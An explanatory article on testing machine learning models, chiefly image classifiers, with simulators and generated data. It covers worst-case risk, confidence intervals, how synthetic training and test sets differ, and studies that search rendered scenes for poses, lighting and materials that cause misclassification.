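# Testing machine learning models with simulators and generated data

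## Fixed test sets, simulators and the basic terms

Simulation-based testing evaluates a trained machine learning model on cases that a computer program has generated, rather than cases collected from the world. The program may draw a street scene from a three-dimensional description, build a face from a list of numbers, or produce a picture from a sentence. Testers decide what goes into each case, so they usually know the right answer in advance. Most of the research comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. The same programs can also generate training data, but that use has its own requirements.

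### Models, loss and test sets

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a category such as "lamp". Training changes the weights in many small steps until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels on a set of examples. The loss measures the disagreement. It is zero for a perfect prediction and larger for a worse one. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) explain in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that developers keep two further sets of labelled data apart from the training set. They use a validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and a test set to check the final model. The weights stay fixed during this final check, and the model being checked is called the model under test.

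What the developers want to know is the model's average-case risk, meaning its expected loss over all the cases it could meet. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, f for the model and L for the loss. If cases come from a distribution p, the average-case risk is

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from p.

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has all the cases. A test set of N examples gives an estimate, the mean loss over the sample:

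R(f) ≈ (1/N) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N) ].

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this mean is the error rate. The estimate is good only if the sample represents p, and Ben Braiek and Khomh think such a sample is often impossible to get in practice.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the best-known source of such test sets in vision. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. An annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and counted an answer as wrong when the correct category was not among the model's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winners' error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, against about 5% for a trained human. That left little room for improvement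 on this measure.

### What a fixed test set misses

*Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which a very low error rate would be alarming. The test set for a self-driving car contains one million images of ordinary road, where the car should keep driving, and one image with a baby in front of the car, where it should stop at once. A model that always keeps driving makes one mistake in 1,000,001 images, an error rate of about 0.0001%. A second model that stops for the baby but brakes needlessly on ten ordinary images has ten times the error rate and would rank below the first. Developers could assign a much larger loss to hitting a baby, but that helps only if someone thought to include that case in the test set.

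For such uses, the worst-case risk, which is the model's highest loss over an allowed range of conditions, matters more. Any classifier will fail on a photograph taken in total darkness, and that failure is of no interest, so Shu and colleagues allow only conditions under which people would still give the image its original label.

A fixed test set is poorly suited to finding worst cases, partly because labelled data are scarce. Manual labelling is slow, expensive and prone to error, and Russakovsky and colleagues call it the most challenging step in building ImageNet. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, study models that use images from a cabin camera to report, for instance, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Early in a car's design, the interior may not exist yet, so there are no photographs to label. Sorokin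 and Friedl add that public datasets are a poor substitute, because a model trained on large amounts of web data has probably seen them already.

The other difficulty is that nobody controlled the conditions in the photographs. The pictures in the ImageNet challenge came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from search engines, and whoever took them chose the light, the angle and the background. If a classifier does badly on photographs of dim kitchens, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the dimness, the clutter or the typical camera height, because the three tend to occur together. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, use lighting as their example of a well-known factor that few datasets vary enough. They argue that a dataset with carefully controlled lighting would be expensive and could still miss part of the range.

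Collecting more photographs is of limited help because the number of possible images multiplies with each condition that can vary. Shu and colleagues describe a rendered scene with 12 numbers, such as the viewing distance and the energy of a lamp. In one of their experiments, nine of these can each take 100 values, which makes 10¹⁸ possible images of a single object. A computer drawing a thousand images a second would need about 32 million years to draw them all. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, call this the combinatorial explosion and conclude that datasets large enough to cover the complexity of real images are impractical. They make an exception for tasks with little variety. In medical scans, for example, the pancreas always lies close to the duodenum, so a dataset of feasible size may be enough.

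### Simulators

A simulator is any program that turns chosen parameters into a labelled case. The simulator parameters, written ρ, are the numbers or words that determine the case, such as an object's pose, the strength of a lamp or a text prompt. ("Parameters" can also mean a model's weights, but here it refers to the simulator.) The parameters also determine the label. When a renderer draws a lamp, the image's label is "lamp". CLEVR, a dataset of rendered shapes with questions, gets its answers from the program that placed the objects in each scene.

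Real cases come from the real distribution p and simulated cases from the simulated distribution q. Ruiz and colleagues describe both in the same way. Hidden factors lie behind every real photograph; the tester can name some of them, such as camera position, and does not even know what others there are. The tester cannot draw from p at will or set its factors. With q the tester can do both, and the worst-case risk becomes something a program can look for:

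W(f) = max over ρ in C of E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from q given ρ,

where C is the allowed range of simulator parameters. The expectation is there because a simulator may leave some details to chance even after the tester has fixed ρ.

The drawback is domain shift, a difference between the data a model is tested on and the data it was trained on or will receive in use. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a model usually works much worse when the conditions of its use change.

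Simulators fall into four kinds, which give the tester different amounts of control.

A graphics renderer computes an image from a description of shapes, surfaces, lights and a camera. Shu and colleagues used the program Blender to draw objects from *ShapeNet* (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015), a large repository of labelled 3D models of everyday objects. The tester can set each factor separately and exactly, but someone has to build or find every object first.

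A parametric face model turns a short list of numbers into a three-dimensional head, which a renderer then draws. Ruiz and colleagues used one called FLAME, whose makers derived its range of head shapes from 3,800 scans of real people. Some of the numbers determine who the person is, and others set the expression or the angle of the head, so a tester can show the same invented person in many poses.

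A learned image generator is a machine learning model trained on many pictures, and its main parameter is usually a text prompt. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind gave such a generator a photograph of a robot's table and a written description of a change, such as a new object or a cloth of another colour. The generator returned the edited picture, and nobody had to model the object in 3D. Sarkar notes in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (2026) that diffusion generators, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, produce more realistic images than rendering programs but are worse at changing one factor without affecting others. For example, a request for a different texture may also change the object's size.

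A world model predicts how a scene will develop in response to actions. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, has one that generates both camera images and lidar data, which are laser measurements of distance. Its engineers control the simulation through driving actions, the layout of the road and its traffic, and plain language, and they have used it to simulate a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. A conventional simulator calculates each new state from explicit rules and can report it, but most world models cannot report theirs. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers that implement a world model and found only six with an interface for reading the state of objects or physical parameters while the simulation runs. Without one, testers may have to work out a simulated pedestrian's exact position from the images.

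### Choosing the cases

Random sampling draws the simulator parameters from a fixed distribution q to estimate the average-case risk under q. Controlled variation changes one property of a simulated scene while holding the others fixed, so a change in the model's answer is evidence that this property affects it. Worst-case search looks for failures by using the results so far to choose each new case.

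Search can find failures far more often than random sampling. In tests with rendered car cabins, Sorokin and Friedl found failure rates up to ten times as high with search as with random scenes. These rates are evidence that the failures exist and that this procedure finds them quickly, but they are not estimates of risk, because the search targeted failures.

Worst-case search is related to earlier work on altering images to fool a network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They named such images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stress that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence. Searching a simulator instead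 alters the scene, by turning the lamp or brightening the light. A camera might one day record the resulting image, whereas a pixel pattern calculated to fool one network is unlikely to turn up by accident.

### A rare condition in 10,000 photographs

Suppose a test set has 10,000 photographs of roads, and 10 of them (0.1%) show a rare condition such as a flooded street. If the model under test gets three of those 10 wrong, those errors add only 0.03 percentage points to its overall error rate, which is easy to miss.

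For flooded streets alone the estimated error rate is 30%, but ten photographs support that figure very weakly. The usual way to express the doubt is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, gives 6.7% to 65.2%. The more familiar textbook formula takes the estimated rate θ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

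standard error = √( θ(1 − θ) / N ),

and gives 1.6% to 58.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for small test sets. In their experiments its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 cases, and a model that got all ten photographs right would receive an interval of zero width, as if its success were certain. (The exact method would still allow an error rate of up to 31%.) They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson, along with the Jeffreys interval, for yes-or-no results. Wilson's method gives 10.8% to 60.3% here. Whichever formula one prefers, the model may fail on one flooded street in nine or on more than half of them.

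The developers would have to collect and label about a million photographs to find 1,000 such photographs, close to the 1,281,167 training images in the ImageNet challenge. A simulator can render 1,000 flooded streets directly. If the model fails on 300 of them, the estimate is again 30%, and the interval shrinks to about 2.8 points either way. This interval assumes that the 1,000 images are independent draws. If the program reuses the same ten streets with small changes, the images are related and the interval is too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard intervals also fail for small test sets made up of groups of related questions.

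Even with independent draws, the narrow interval describes the error rate under q, that is, on flooded streets as this simulator draws them. The rate on real flooded streets may lie well outside the interval, because the simulated water may reflect light wrongly or the program may flood kinds of street that seldom flood. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), a paper on the virtual testing of self-driving cars, treats the fidelity of synthetic images as a critical open question. The Gemini Robotics Team could check its simulator because it ran the same tasks on real robots. The simulated trials ranked eight versions of the robot's control model correctly but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. More simulated trials would have measured the predicted rates more precisely without bringing them closer to the real ones.

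## Training on synthetic data and testing on it: what each requires

Developers can use a simulator's output to train a model or to test one that is already trained. A set of labeled images that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, a study of drone images, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have judged most synthetic aerial images only as training data.

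### What counts as success

Training on simulated cases from q produces a model f_q. The data are good for training if R_p(f_q), the model's average-case risk on real cases, is low. The model's performance on the simulated cases does not matter in itself.

In testing, the model f stays as it is. The data are good if its results on simulated cases match its results on real ones, whether those results are good or bad. A tester who wants to know the average-case risk needs R_q(f) ≈ R_p(f). A tester who is looking for particular failures needs a match case by case. Ruiz and colleagues write this requirement down for simulator settings that have a real counterpart, such as the same angle of the head under the same light. If L_s is the model's loss on the simulated case and L_r its loss on the real one, they require

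P( |L_s − L_r| < ε ) > θ,

where ε is small and θ is a probability close to 1. They call this a moderately strong assumption. The degree to which it holds is the transfer of test results. A failure on simulated data with no counterpart on real data is a false alarm.

Suppose a classifier misreads 2% of real road signs and 40% of cartoonish ones. Testing it on the cartoons would overstate its error rate on real signs twentyfold. The same cartoons could still be good training data if a new classifier trained on them read real signs well.

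### Realism, labels, coverage and checks

A training image does not have to look real, as long as the model learns the right things from it. In a test, however, an unrealistic image makes failures hard to interpret. If a model misses a pedestrian in simulated fog, the cause may be the fog itself or the unrealistic way the simulator draws it. The simulation only has to be accurate in the features that affect the model's answer, but testers rarely know which features those are.

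Label errors also affect training and testing differently. In a large training set, random errors partly cancel out, although systematic ones teach the model a wrong rule. In a test, any wrong label can cause a correct answer to be recorded as a failure. If a model's true error rate is 2% and a further 2% of the labels are wrong at random, the measured error rate is about 4%, and roughly half of the recorded failures are false alarms. Worst-case search tends to make this worse, because it looks for high losses and a correct answer to a mislabelled case has a high loss.

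A test case has label validity if it shows what its label says, as people would judge it. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) gives an example of how this can fail in tests that use a learned image generator to make rendered scenes look more realistic. The search for test cases may choose a rover position from which a small rock is visible, and the generator may then leave the rock out of the picture. If the label still lists a rock, a model that correctly reports none is marked wrong. To get valid labels for generated pictures of debris on roads, Zhi and colleagues screened the pictures with a program and had a person review each one that passed. An annotator then drew boxes around the debris by hand, and a second person checked the boxes.

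Synthetic training data have to cover the real distribution. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove this for classifiers with two categories, assuming that the same rule assigns labels to real and simulated cases. If every kind of real case also appears in the simulated data, and not vastly less often, a classifier trained on enough simulated data approaches the accuracy it would have reached with real data. If some real cases lie outside the simulated distribution, two classifiers can agree on every simulated case but give opposite answers on those real cases, and more simulated data will not help determine which classifier is right.

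Superfluous cases do less harm. In one experiment, Odunlami and colleagues placed the real data on a ring and spread the synthetic data over a whole disc containing the ring. Networks trained on the disc learned at about the same rate as those trained on the ring, though their results varied much more when the training sets were small. Odunlami and colleagues recommend using many more synthetic examples than would be needed with real data.

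In testing, how much coverage is needed depends on what the test is for. One valid case is enough to show that a failure exists, but estimating average-case risk requires both coverage and the right proportions of cases. If a model errs on 30% of flooded streets and 1% of dry ones, and one street in a thousand is flooded, its overall error rate is 1.03%. A simulator that floods half the streets would give an estimate of 15.5%. The tester can correct this by weighting the cases if the real proportions are known. The same flood-heavy set might be well suited to training the model.

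Weighting synthetic data cannot make up for cases that are missing from it. Zhi and colleagues compared real and synthetic drone images of five kinds of scene, including illegal parking and water rescue. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. In three of the five scenes, about 1% or less of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. The share would have been 25% if the sizes had matched. A detector that misses small objects could do well when tested on these synthetic images.

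It is easier to check whether synthetic data works for training than for testing. If a model trained on synthetic images scores well on a real test set, the training data worked, however odd the images were. To check a synthetic test, developers need to know how the model performs on real data, which is what they hoped to learn from the simulator. They can partly get around this problem by comparing simulated and real results where they have both, and assuming that the agreement extends to conditions where they don't. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, suggest a more modest use for synthetic tests. A failure on synthetic data shows where a model might fail, which helps developers decide which expensive real data to collect next.

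### Four combinations of training and test data

*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, a 2017 paper on generated medical data, uses the names "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" and "Train on Real, Test on Synthetic". The other two combinations are training and testing on real data only, and training and testing on synthetic data only.

Models are ordinarily trained and tested on real data. For example, in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, Jin and Rinard (2020) trained a classifier on the 39,209 training photographs of a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign. It correctly classified 98% of the benchmark's test photographs, compared with 98.8% for people.

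Researchers usually find out whether synthetic data are worth training on by training a model on them and testing it on real data. Wang, Liao and Shao (2020), in *Surpassing Real-World Source Training Data*, built a set of 1.8 million images of 8,000 invented people for person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. Kang (2022) reports in *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* that models trained on this and similar sets did better on unfamiliar real data than models trained on public collections of real images.

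Most simulator-based testing, including the trials of robot control models in a learned world model, combines real training data with synthetic test data. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) reports a favourable result for this combination. The experimenters trained many image classifiers and an image generator on the same photographs, then used each classifier's accuracy on the generated pictures directly as a prediction of its accuracy on real test photographs. The predictions had an R² of 0.804 for one collection of photographs and 0.918 for another, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The result concerns overall accuracy on ordinary images, so the classifiers may still have failed on different individual pictures in the generated and real sets.

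When both training and test data are synthetic, the score measures how well the model has learned the simulated environment. Such experiments are useful for comparing learning methods under controlled conditions, but they provide no evidence about performance on real images unless they also include a real test set.

### Traffic signs

Jin and Rinard also trained classifiers on synthetic signs, starting from a single clean pictogram of each of the 43 kinds. Their program rotated and distorted the pictograms and pasted them onto backgrounds that made them hard to recognise. It often used the previous training image as the next background, so the new sign appeared on top of one with a different label. It also altered pixels to raise the classifier's loss. The purpose was to stop the classifier from relying on backgrounds, and the resulting pictures looked nothing like a street.

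| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Real photographs | 98% |
| 100,000 synthetic signs on realistic backgrounds | Real photographs | 79.2% |
| Pictograms on random backgrounds | Real photographs | 72.0% |
| Pictograms with the full method | Real photographs | 95.9% |
| Real photographs | Pictograms, backgrounds altered without limit | 0% |

The unrealistic images made much better training data than the realistic ones. The comparison is imperfect because another research group obtained the 79.2% figure, but Jin and Rinard's own variants support the same conclusion. Reusing old images as backgrounds, without the pixel changes, gave 87.3%.

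The last row of the table uses similar images as a test. The classifier that scored 98% on real photographs did worse on the unaltered synthetic signs. A program then changed the background pixels to make the classifier fail, and accuracy dropped quickly, eventually reaching zero. The program didn't change the signs themselves, and people could still read them easily, so invalid labels don't explain the failures.

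Jin and Rinard conclude that classifiers trained on natural images can come to depend too much on the background. The experiment supports this only for backgrounds designed to defeat the classifier, so the zero accuracy it found does not estimate accuracy in traffic. The smaller loss of accuracy on the unaltered signs is also ambiguous, because the classifier had never seen clean pictograms in training. Classifiers trained on pictograms had an advantage in this test that they would not have on a street.

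Domain randomisation takes the same idea further. Jin and Rinard describe it as training on synthetic data that vary more than the conditions the model will meet, for instance with extreme lighting and camera angles, in the hope that the added robustness carries over to real images. It is particularly common in robotics. A robot trained on scenes with tables of many colours and lamps in impossible places may cope with a real kitchen, because the kitchen may differ no more from those scenes than they differ from each other.

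The same scenes would be a misleading test set for a model trained on photographs. The model's average error rate on them would be a poor estimate of its error rate on real photographs, because impossible lamps are common in these scenes. Unless the tester first narrowed the allowed range, a worst-case search would probably end at a scene that will never occur in reality.

### Two ways to tune a simulator

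Some programs adjust the simulator automatically. Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018) did so for training in *Learning to Simulate*, and Ruiz later led the work on testing face recognition. Both methods use a policy, a probability distribution π over simulator parameters that the program gradually shifts towards more rewarding settings. After drawing K settings ρ₁ … ρ_K, it changes the policy in the direction

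(1/K) × Σ (R_k − b) ∇ log π(ρ_k),

where R_k is the reward for setting k and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Settings with above-average rewards become more likely. The two methods differ in what they reward.

In *Learning to Simulate*, each setting describes a whole dataset. The program generates the dataset, trains a model on it and uses the model's accuracy on real validation images as the reward. *Meta-Sim*, by Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019), instead starts from a rough description of how scenes are put together and learns to change details, such as the positions of cars, so that the rendered images statistically resemble real ones. It can also use a small set of labelled real images to reward changes that make the trained model more accurate.

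In the testing method, Ruiz and colleagues keep the model fixed. The program renders a case for each setting, runs the model on it and rewards the policy for a high loss. It stops as soon as one loss exceeds a chosen threshold and reports that case and its settings. Each step takes much less computation than in *Learning to Simulate*, because the program only runs a network instead of training one.

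The testing loop also lacks the safeguard that real data provide in training. In *Learning to Simulate*, a simulator setting that produces useless images lowers the reward, because the trained model then does badly on real photographs. In the testing loop, a nonsensical image may earn a high reward, and there are no real data to correct this. Only the allowed range C keeps the search among sensible cases, so what the result means depends in large part on the tester's choice of C.

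### Uses that mix the two

Developers often add the failures they find to the training data. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Strike (with) a Pose*, after searching for poses in which image classifiers mislabel rendered objects. They retrained one classifier, AlexNet, on its original ImageNet photographs together with misclassified poses of 30 objects. On random poses of those objects, the median error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects left out of the retraining, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The rate of errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 87.8% to 1.9% for the objects used in retraining and from 48.2% to 33.3% for the others.

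Without the seven held-out objects, the retraining would have looked almost completely successful. Once a case has been used in training, it can no longer test whether the model generalises, and the retrained network is a new model that needs new tests. The experiment also shows that fixing a failure takes much more data than finding one. A single school bus in a strange pose can reveal that a network mislabels some views of buses, but thirty objects in a great many poses were too few to teach AlexNet to recognise other objects from odd angles. Alcorn and colleagues think that many more objects might help, but suspect that future models will need to represent three-dimensional shape better.

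Choosing between models is a form of testing, since each candidate's weights stay fixed, but it requires less than estimating risk does. A simulator that makes every model look ten points worse still ranks them correctly. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) shows that a comparison can be correct even when the synthetic and real distributions differ. *Synthetic Data* (2022) describes how analysts can use this by choosing a type of model on synthetic data and then training it on real data. For data that resemble physical measurements, *Synthics* (2026) reports a close match between the real and synthetic rankings of a learning program's settings.

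To test the idea, Kang ranked ten methods for person re-identification on real and synthetic test sets and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Real datasets do not agree perfectly with each other either, so Kang checked whether a synthetic set agreed with them any less than they agreed among themselves. A statistical test found no difference for a synthetic set called ClonedPerson, and Kang concluded that it is as reliable as real data for this purpose. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because three real datasets allow few comparisons, and a test based on so few can easily miss a difference that exists.

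Zhi and colleagues found one case in which synthetic data ranked systems in the same order as real data and one in which it did not. In the first, four systems looked for debris on roads in 76 real and 200 synthetic images. They were scored by F1, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections and is 1 for a perfect result. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, by 0.076 to 0.205, but their order stayed the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash led by a wide margin on both sets, with 0.742 against 0.542 for the runner-up on real images and 0.667 against 0.443 on synthetic ones. It stayed first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set. The kinds of error did change, however, and one system, Rex-Omni, went from about 2 false detections per image on the real set to more than 10 on the synthetic set.

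In the other case, four detectors looked for vehicles and pedestrians, and all scored higher on the synthetic images. RF-DETR gained 20 points on a scale of 100, whereas Faster R-CNN gained only 6 and fell from first place to last. The order reversed in three of the six pairs of detectors. However, the best and worst detectors were only 2.2 points apart on the real images, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate the statistical uncertainty for this case. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Still, it would make sense to trust a synthetic ranking more when the gaps between models are large compared with the differences in how far their scores shift between real and synthetic images.

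Using one generator for both training and test data is the riskiest of these practices. A model can learn the generator's peculiarities during training and then score better on the test because of them. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) warns that this biases the error estimate, and recommends testing each model on data from generators it was not trained on. That reduces the bias but does not remove faults that all the generators share.

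Odunlami and colleagues examined how misleading a test on synthetic data can be. They had a model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats, then gave the descriptions to four image generators, which produced 32,200 synthetic counterparts. They trained a classifier on correct labels for the synthetic images and deliberately inverted labels for the real ones. The classifier would have looked excellent in a test that used only synthetic images, where its error rate was at most 0.5%, but it got up to 99.25% of real test images wrong.

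Odunlami and colleagues acknowledge that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. They also trained 90 networks of different designs in the usual way, on synthetic images alone. Networks that made fewer errors on synthetic test images tended to make fewer on real ones, and for the best generator the relationship was strong (r² = 0.92). The synthetic error rate was a fair guide to which networks were better, but a strong correlation does not mean that the two error rates were equal. It is still unclear why ordinary training avoids the bad solutions.

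### Measures of data quality

Training a model to find out whether a dataset is good takes time and money, so developers would like to compute the answer from the images instead. In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) compared twelve measures of the similarity between real and synthetic images with published results for 21 versions of datasets. No measure was best throughout. LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how similar two images look, had a correlation of 0.585 with the results. LoFTR, which matches points in one image with points in another, had a correlation of 0.545, but this fell to 0.160 when they left out one group of datasets with images of metal industrial parts.

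Even these figures may overstate how good the measures are, because the calculation pools scores from different tasks that have no common scale. Within groups of related datasets, the correlation for LPIPS was only 0.351. Bartkowiak and colleagues also combined a measure of appearance with one of geometry, and the combined formula had a correlation of 0.834 on the data they had fitted it to. When they fitted it to some groups of datasets and applied it to others, the typical correlation ranged from 0.529 to 0.841, depending on how many groups they used. In 19% of these trials the correlation was negative, meaning that better scores went with worse results. They conclude that developers still have to train a model and check it on real data.

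Most of this evidence is about training. Only six of the 21 versions involved training a model on real images and testing it on synthetic ones, and the outcome in those six was the model's score on the synthetic images. That score does not show whether the images make a good test. If real fog halves a detector's accuracy, simulated fog should halve it too, and a measure that favours images on which the detector scores well would favour fog that is too thin. The study therefore does not show whether any of the twelve measures predicts how well test results on synthetic images hold for real ones.

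A measure that works for training may be wrong for testing. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) reports that developers choosing synthetic examples to add to a training set should match the covariance of the real data (how strongly features vary and how they vary together) and can ignore a difference in the averages. Selecting examples this way did as well as or better than several recent selection methods.

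A difference in averages may greatly change a fixed model's outputs. Suppose a classifier computes w·x + b from an image's features x and labels the image "pedestrian" if the result is positive. If the simulator shifts the features of every image by the same amount d, each result changes by w·d. The covariance of the features stays the same, but if w·d is negative and large enough in magnitude, the classifier will miss every pedestrian in the test.

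## Searching a renderer for images that object classifiers get wrong

In three studies from 2017 to 2020, a program altered a rendered scene until an image classifier gave it the wrong label. The studies differ in what the program could alter, how it searched and what images the classifiers were trained on. Two of them used classifiers trained on rendered images much like the test images. Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier trained only on photographs, so they also had to find out whether its errors came from the poses of the objects or from the look of the renderings.

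### Gradients through a renderer

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, asked whether small physical changes to a scene can mislead a network in the way that small pixel changes can. They placed a renderer r in front of a classifier f. The renderer turns a scene description X into an image, and the classifier turns the image into a probability for each category:

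Z = f( r(X) ).

The search starts from a scene that the classifier labels correctly and tries to lower P, the probability of the correct category. This requires the gradient of P, which lists how fast P rises or falls as each number in X increases.

A differentiable renderer computes pixels with formulas that have known derivatives. The chain rule then gives the slope for the scene's d-th number:

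∂P/∂X_d = Σ (∂P/∂Y_i) × (∂Y_i/∂X_d),

where the sum runs over all pixel values Y_i. The first factor is the effect of a pixel on the classifier's answer, and the second is the effect of the scene on that pixel. A program can compute all the slopes in one backward pass, much as it does when training a network. Zeng and colleagues kept only the sign of each slope, moved every number a small step in the direction that lowered P, and repeated this up to 120 times.

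Most renderers, including Blender, do not supply derivatives. The alternative is finite differences, which means rendering the scene twice, with one number slightly raised and then slightly lowered:

∂P/∂X_d ≈ [ P(X + δe_d) − P(X − δe_d) ] / 2δ.

Here δ is a small step (0.0001 in the object experiments) and e_d selects the number to change. Suppose P is 0.9002 when a lamp is brightened by δ and 0.9004 when it is dimmed by δ. The slope is −0.0002/0.0002 = −1, so the search should brighten the lamp to lower P.

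This takes two renderings for every number in the scene description. A scene described by 14 numbers needs 28 renderings per step, which is manageable. But a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has 602,112 values, and estimating a full gradient over them would take 1.2 million runs of the classifier. Zeng and colleagues reduced the computation by updating only a random selection of the numbers at each step.

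Zeng and colleagues tested two networks, the eight-layer AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34. Both had been trained first on ImageNet photographs and then on rendered ShapeNet objects from 55 categories. AlexNet classified 73.59% of new renderings correctly, and ResNet-34 classified 79.35% correctly. For the search, they used 233 images that both networks classified correctly. Each was among the five images in its category that ResNet-34 classified with the highest confidence.

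The program could use the differentiable renderer to alter the lighting, the material (how a surface reflects light) and the surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each visible point). It could not change any pixel by more than 18 on a scale from 0 to 255. For comparison, a separate search changed the pixels directly. The table gives the share of images for which each search produced a wrong label.

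| What the search could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels | 100% | 99.57% |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 88.41% |
| Lighting | 29.61% | 14.16% |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.42% | 94.85% |

The renderer stores a separate surface normal for every pixel, so the search could adjust the shading almost point by point. A real object is unlikely to have exactly the tiny bumps this produces, which makes the high success rate for surface normals less worrying than it seems. Lighting and material each affect many pixels at once, so it is much harder to use them to create a pattern that fools the classifier. The successful lighting changes for ResNet-34 also altered the image nearly six times as much as the successful pixel changes did. The figures of 14.16% and 3.43% are therefore better evidence about changes that might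 occur naturally.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reproduce the harmful pixel patterns by changing the scene. For AlexNet, the wrong label remained in only eight cases, and the original label returned in the vast majority. Either the renderer cannot produce these patterns or the search failed to find the scenes that would.

In a further experiment with Blender, the program could change 14 numbers: five for the lighting and three each for the object's colour, position and rotation. It started from 102 confidently recognised images, two from each of 51 categories, and paid a penalty for visible changes to the image. It found a failure in 14 cases for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34. A pixel search with the same number of steps succeeded in 99 cases for AlexNet and all 102 for ResNet-34. (Zeng and colleagues found much the same contrast when they applied the method to questions about rendered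 scenes.)

The program had 500 steps to search against AlexNet but only 200 against ResNet-34, so these numbers do not show that ResNet-34 is more robust. A gradient search can also get stuck and miss a failure, so six is the minimum number of images with a failure nearby, and some of the other 96 may have one too.

The failures are easier to interpret than pixel patterns, because each consists of a few named changes. Zeng and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the changes they had found in lighting, rotation, position and colour. In one image, the effects of colour and rotation roughly added up. In another, rotation did little by itself but lowered the classifier's confidence by 26% when combined with the colour change, an effect that a tester varying one property at a time would have missed.

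### Thirty objects in random poses

Zeng and colleagues looked for failures close to a given image. Alcorn and colleagues let the object turn and move freely in front of the camera. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs.

They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that the network recognised best, mostly vehicles and other things found on streets. To check the renderings, they showed Inception-v3 each object in 36 ordinary views, turning it in steps of 30° at three distances. The network was right 83.23% of the time, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. This comparison favours the renderings, because the photographs covered all 1,000 categories while the objects were chosen partly because the network recognised them. Still, the 83% score shows that the network could handle rendered images.

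A closer check paired each of 56 photographs with a rendering of the same object in the same pose on the same background. Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same label in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%). In the other 16, some difference between the photograph and the rendering changed the label. The renderings are good enough for measuring large changes in accuracy, but any one failure could be due to the rendering.

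The main experiment was a random search. For every image, the program randomly chose the object's horizontal, vertical and depth positions and its three angles of rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). The background was plain grey so that it gave no clue to the object's class. Inception-v3 correctly classified a median of 3.09% of the images per object. Brighter or darker light made little difference.

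Some failures were close to poses that the network recognised. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and replaced one of the six pose numbers with random values. A random pitch typically caused an error 83% of the time, and a random horizontal position 42%. The smallest rotation they found that caused an error was typically about 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw.

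Failures are so common that a simple search can find one. Gradients help when the tester wants a particular error, such as a pose in which the network labels a bus a punching bag. Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to find a pose that produces a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in a median of 78% of trials, finite-difference gradients in 92%, and gradients from a differentiable renderer in only 32%. The differentiable renderer's gradients were noisy, and it needed slightly different settings, so the comparison is not exact. Finite differences with an ordinary renderer worked well for this search over six numbers.

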